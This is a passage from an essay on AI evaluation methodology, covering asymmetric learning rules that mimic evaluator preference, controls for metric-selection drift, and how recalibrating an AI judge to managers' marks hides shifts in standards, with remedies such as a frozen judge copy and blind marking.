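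The effect of a learning rule can also easily look like the influence of an evaluator. *EPC* (2026) describes a procedure for measuring how far an agent takes on its evaluator's preferences. The agent has eleven strategies, and it adds 0.08 to a strategy's weight when the evaluator prefers that strategy's answer and subtracts 0.04 when the evaluator doesn't. Even if the evaluator decided by coin toss, a strategy would gain weight on average each time the agent tried it, so early luck could look like a preference. *EPC* acknowledges that this imbalance may inflate its results, and a run with a coin-tossing evaluator would show by how much.

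A similar control would test the drift hypothesis. A team could maintain two copies of a system and draw modifications for both from the same candidates, choosing by the usual metrics for the first copy and at random for the second. Outside raters would judge both copies on qualities the metrics don't cover. If only the first copy gets worse, selection is the likely cause. The team would have to keep the ratings out of later decisions, or they would become another metric to select on. If the raters and the metrics miss the same problems, as users and reward signals did at OpenAI, the two copies may look equally good while one is getting worse.

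### When two evaluators follow each other

The retailer checks its AI judge against its managers' marks. If it also recalibrates the judge to their latest marks every few months, the judge will drift whenever the managers' standards do. Suppose the managers mark the same work 0.02 lower each quarter. After two years, an unchanged assistant that used to score 0.82 scores 0.66. The judge and the managers agree perfectly throughout, and if the managers also relabel the anchors each time, the anchor alarm doesn't go off.

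Let the managers' average mark be q + h and the judge's be q + j, where q is the true quality of the work and h and j are how generous each evaluator is. Recalibration makes j equal to h, so both marks become q + h. If both then fall by 0.16, the assistant may have got worse by 0.16, the managers may have become stricter by 0.16, or the fall may be any mixture of the two. Collecting more marks can't distinguish these cases, because they all produce the same marks. Before recalibration, the judge's marks were at least separate evidence, because they didn't depend on h.

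The judge's scores can also influence the managers' scores. Suppose the managers would give a set of conversations 0.80 on their own, but they see the judge's score of 0.60 first and settle on 0.70. If the retailer then recalibrates the judge to 0.70, the disagreement disappears and the judge seems to have improved, even though half the gap closed because the managers moved towards the judge's score.

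The retailer can prevent much of this if it keeps running one copy of the judge that nobody recalibrates. That copy may be stale, but it is independent of the managers' later marks. If it still gives current work about 0.82 while the recalibrated judge gives 0.66, the recalibration accounts for the difference. The managers should also mark conversations before they see any AI score. As a further test, the retailer can pause recalibration for a quarter. If the managers' marks then stop shifting too, the managers were probably following the judge.

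Outside raters who have never seen the judge's scores can provide another reference by rating a mix of old and new conversations under January's instructions. Their standards may have changed too, since newcomers to Chatbot Arena seemed to have become harder to please before they joined. If the retailer has overwritten the original labels and deleted the old transcripts, nobody can establish how strict the managers were in January, because even a perfectly consistent outside rater can judge only the conversations that remain.
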